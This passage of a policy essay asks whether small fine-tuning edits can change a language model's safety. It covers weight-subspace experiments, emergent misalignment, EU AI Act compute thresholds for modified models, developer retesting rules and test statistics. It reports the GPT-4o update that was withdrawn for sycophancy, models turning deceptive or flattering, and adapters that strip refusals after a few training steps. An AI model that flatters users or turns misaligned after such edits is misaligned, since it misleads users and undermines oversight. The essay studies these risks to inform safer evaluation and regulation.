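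A more realistic test used training data that was 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. After training, the seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 81% on GSM8K, up from 74%, and its average harmfulness rose from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the models, removing the part of the update in the alignment directions reduced both harmfulness and maths skill. It reduced maths skill more than removing random directions did, and it did not improve safety more.

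Perhaps safety has its own directions and this method picked the wrong ones. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates with one another. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of two updates, all at right angles within each set, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_1^{\top}Q_2$. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. For random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, it averages $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$, so sets of 100 and 200 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 5%.

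All the pairs of updates overlapped more than random sets would, and the largest overlap was between the harmful update and the maths update. If there were a shared safety region, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment update, since one undoes what the other did. In the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update also overlapped most with the maths update. The models' internal values showed no separate region either, because the values for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths prompts.

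These experiments cover flat, linear regions in fairly small models, with maths as the only useful skill. They don't rule out a more complicated separation. Overlap also doesn't measure what an update does along its directions, so an update and its exact reverse overlap completely.

Other results suggest that safety is partly concentrated in particular parts of a model. Damaging fewer than 0.5% of neurons caused most of the worst-case rise in one alignment loss, and penalizing movement away from an alignment direction made fine-tuning safer. Protecting those parts can be worthwhile, but the argument depends on the much stronger claim that no edit outside the protected region can affect safety, and none of these experiments supports that.

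### "Safety training moved the weights little, so it is shallow"

Here a small edit leads to a pessimistic conclusion:

- Safety training moved the weights only a short way.
- A short move makes only a superficial change.
- Therefore the model's safety is shallow and easy to undo.

The assumption that a small edit has a small effect fails for the same reason. The training that turned Qwen2.5 into a chat model, of which safety training was only a part, changed its behaviour far more than much larger random edits did.

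The conclusion may still be true, and there is better evidence for it. Ten training steps on harmful examples were enough to find a direction in which safety collapsed, which shows directly that safety is easy to undo. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their pretrained versions token by token and found that on harmful requests the two diverged mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. Researchers can measure this kind of shallowness in behaviour without knowing how far the weights moved.

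Whether a model's safety looks deep or shallow depends on the test, since models stay safe under a lot of random noise. A developer who calls a model's safety shallow should name the kind of change that removes it.

### "The edit is too small to need a new assessment"

The last argument is about policy:

- Edits below a certain size rarely change a model in ways that matter.
- Assessing every edited model would cost more than it is worth.
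- Therefore edits below that size need no new assessment.

This argument allows for some mistakes, so a single counterexample doesn't defeat it. It depends on whether the chosen measure separates risky edits from harmless ones well enough, and on where the threshold is set. The European Union has adopted such a threshold.

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Many companies adapt models that someone else built, but the Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider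 itself.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion", the Commission takes this to be so when

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

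where $C$ is the amount of computing used in training. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. For other general-purpose models it is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. These are usually lower than a third of the true figure, because most models in each class used more computing than the number that defines the class. A company that lacks the information therefore usually faces the stricter test.

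The rule applies only to changes made by someone other than the original provider. The Commission treats the original provider's later changes, however large, as part of the same model's lifecycle. For models with systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing the risks throughout that lifecycle.

### How far below the threshold an adapter falls

Training and fine-tuning both take roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the threshold is a third of the tokens in the original training, whatever the model's size. A model with eight billion weights might have been trained on 15 trillion tokens, which puts its threshold at five trillion.

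Betley and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with 6,000 examples. If each had 500 tokens, one pass through them would total three million tokens.

| For a model with eight billion weights | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| One-third threshold | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Fallback threshold | $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Adapter trained on 6,000 examples | $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ |

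The adapter run uses about 1.7 million times less computing than the main threshold and 230,000 times less than the fallback. A company could repeat it every day for 600 years and stay below the fallback. Knowledge editing and rounding use even less computing, and often involve no training.

The European Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, it explains that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. Even a company that reaches the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

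The European Commission chose computing power mostly for practical reasons. It combines the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. A relative threshold treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing. The Commission also expects that anyone who uses a third of the original computing will have used a great deal of data and changed the model significantly.

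That reasoning suits the copyright policy and the summary of training data. Both are about data, so a measure that grows with the amount of data is a sensible trigger for them, but it is a poor one for a new assessment of systemic risk. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk, but the same is true of much smaller ones. Surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, which was produced with a few thousand training examples.

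The threshold determines only who counts as the model's provider, so falling below it doesn't make a modification officially safe. A company that builds the modified model into a product may have separate duties under the Act's rules for AI systems. But if it has none, and the original provider never sees the modified version, nobody has a duty under the rules for general-purpose models to test that version.

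The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Three weeks later the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

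The figures could still change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Raising the $10^{25}$ figure would also raise the fallback threshold for systemic-risk models, so even fewer modifications would count.

### Measuring behaviour, or checking the proxy first

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) start with how much a modified model's behaviour has changed, and treat computing power as a possible predictor of that change. They wrote their study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, so it does not represent the Commission's position.

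Their preferred measure is a capability profile, which scores a model's level in each of four broad cognitive domains. If $C_{o,i}$ is the original model's level in domain $i$ and $C_{a,i}$ is the altered model's, the distance between them is

$$d = \sum_{i} \lvert C_{o,i} - C_{a,i} \rvert$$

An advantage of this sum is that successive changes add up. If one update raises a model's level in one domain by 2 and the next raises its level in another domain by 1, the total distance is 3. A regulator could therefore notice a large change made in small steps, as long as later steps don't reverse earlier ones.

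The alternative is to compare answers to individual questions. Two models with 80% accuracy will often agree by chance, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what that probability would be if they were equally accurate but otherwise independent. With four options and 80% accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.90 then gives a score of about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

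Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because they capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of questions. But these profiles leave a serious gap for safety, because a model can become deceptive or flattering while its abilities stay the same, and its profile would hardly change. The researchers recognize this and suggest adding a profile of a model's *propensities*, meaning what it tends to do, but leave that for later work.

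They accept that regulators may want a proxy that is easier to measure, such as the amount of computing or data, or the size of the weight update. But they argue that regulators need evidence before relying on any of these, and they outline how to get it. Researchers would take one common method, such as fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, apply it to several models at varying strengths, and measure the change in each model's profile. They would set a threshold only if the proxy predicted that change well enough. They would need to repeat the work for each method, because the same amount of computing can have different effects in an adapter and in full fine-tuning. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one.

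The Commission's guidelines offer no experiment of this kind to support the figure of one third. They rest it on an expectation.

Under European law, a change to a high-risk AI system is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the rules or alters the system's purpose. The size of the change is not part of the test. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain why this test is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. To plan for future fine-tuning, a provider would need a limit on how much behaviour can change for a given amount of fine-tuning. They know of no technique that provides such a limit and doubt that anyone will develop one soon. The mathematical bounds described earlier support their doubt, since the valid ones cover only tiny edits.

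In 2025, Philipp Hacker, a legal scholar, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, proposed a compromise test that combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether a modification introduces new risks or worsens existing ones. The review should catch an adapter trained to remove a model's refusals, because the adapter's purpose is obvious. It is less likely to catch unexpected side effects, so it would work best alongside tests of the modified model.

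### When developers have to test again

Developers' own safety frameworks have also used increases in computing power to decide when to re-evaluate models. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for evaluations after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

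All three companies have since revised these documents. The time limits were a useful addition because they prompted new tests after a long series of small changes. But the frameworks mainly covered dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, so they could miss a change in how a model treated its users.

In Europe, the main standard is now the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, covers models with systemic risk and requires signatories to run light, often automated tests throughout a model's life. Companies choose the trigger points for these tests and justify them in their frameworks. The triggers can depend on time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model.

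A company must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, including through further training. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

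The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on light capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The shortcut also requires that the company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would increase the risk. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in these judgements.

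These rules are better than a threshold on edit size because they depend on what the model does. But they require a company to look closely only after some sign of a change, and the light tests meant to provide that sign can do so only for the behaviours they cover.

### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, withdrawn for sycophancy, shows that behavioural tests can miss a change in behaviour. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI intended the update to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". The automated tests and the user trial did not flag a problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

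OpenAI released the update anyway. When users complained, it first changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, then restored the previous version of the model. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

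Because the weight distance wasn't published, we can't tell from this episode whether it would have given a warning. The episode does show that retesting can miss a change in behaviour if nobody tests for it. The people who noticed something wrong were using the model without a fixed list of questions, so the decision to release a model should take some account of open-ended testing by people.

### What repeated tests can establish

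Tests on an edited model have one great advantage over its weight distance, which is that they support a definite statement about how often it fails. If each trial has a probability $p$ of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

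| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The bound holds only for the kind of input that the trials sampled. If a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and finds no failure, the failure rate in ordinary use is probably below 0.1%. The result doesn't limit the failure rate for prompts in another language, long conversations, or prompts from someone deliberately looking for a weakness.

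The trials also have to be independent. Asking 30 prompts 100 times each makes 3,000 trials but covers only 30 prompts, so even if the model passes every time, up to about 10% of all prompts could still cause failures. Marking errors matter too. If the person or model marking the answers misses one failure in five, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean trials is about 0.125%.

Even a failure rate of 0.1% can matter. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the withdrawn update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, failures in 0.1% of conversations would add up to 500,000 a week. For a small company with 200 customers, the same rate might be acceptable.

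Comparing an edited model with its base takes more work when the base already fails sometimes. A developer needs about 3,800 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same prompts for both models can reduce that number, because some prompts are harder than others for any model.

Tests of this size are practical for many adapters. Writing an answer takes about two operations per weight for each token, so 3,000 answers of 500 tokens from the eight-billion-weight model would need about $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations. That is a sixth of the computing in the adapter run described above, not counting reading the prompts and marking the answers. Finding new ways for a model to fail takes more work. Experts may need weeks to test whether it helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and tests on long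 tasks can take far more resources than short questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe measuring behavioural change as "moderately burdensome".

A developer can save money by running a fixed set of tests after every edit and testing more thoroughly only when there are signs of a problem. Running the unedited model twice on the fixed set would show how much answers vary by chance. More thorough testing could follow if answers changed unusually often, if a few prompts showed very large divergences, or if the new training data was close to a sensitive subject. An unusually large weight update is also a good reason to test further, as the ROME edits that destroyed models showed. The fixed set is still needed when the update is unusually small.

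### The case for a simple threshold

A company can work out its training compute before it starts, so it knows which duties will apply, but it can't know in advance how a model will behave after fine-tuning. A Commission spokesperson similarly called the $10^{23}$ threshold for general-purpose models a fairly straightforward criterion that companies should find easy to apply, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

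Behavioural tests are also easier to dispute than compute. Gupta and colleagues got very different misalignment rates from the same answers by changing the judge and the scoring rules. A company trying to avoid new duties could pick the tests on which its model had changed least, or train the model to do well on a test known in advance. Companies still have to estimate compute, though, and regulators may have to rely on the figures they report.

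Imposing full provider duties on every adapted model would also be disproportionate. Developers have made very large numbers of these models, many as hobbies or for a single office task. The duties would discourage useful work, and the regulator couldn't read all the paperwork.

These are good reasons to have a simple threshold for the heaviest duties, but weaker reasons to require nothing below it. A regulator could keep the one-third rule for full provider status and ask companies that publicly release smaller modifications to run a short, standard set of safety tests and publish the results. It could also use triggers that are as easy to check as compute, such as whether the training data included harmful answers or whether the developer set out to remove refusals.

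Even light duties would burden some small developers, and a standard set of tests would go out of date. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could use without much difficulty.
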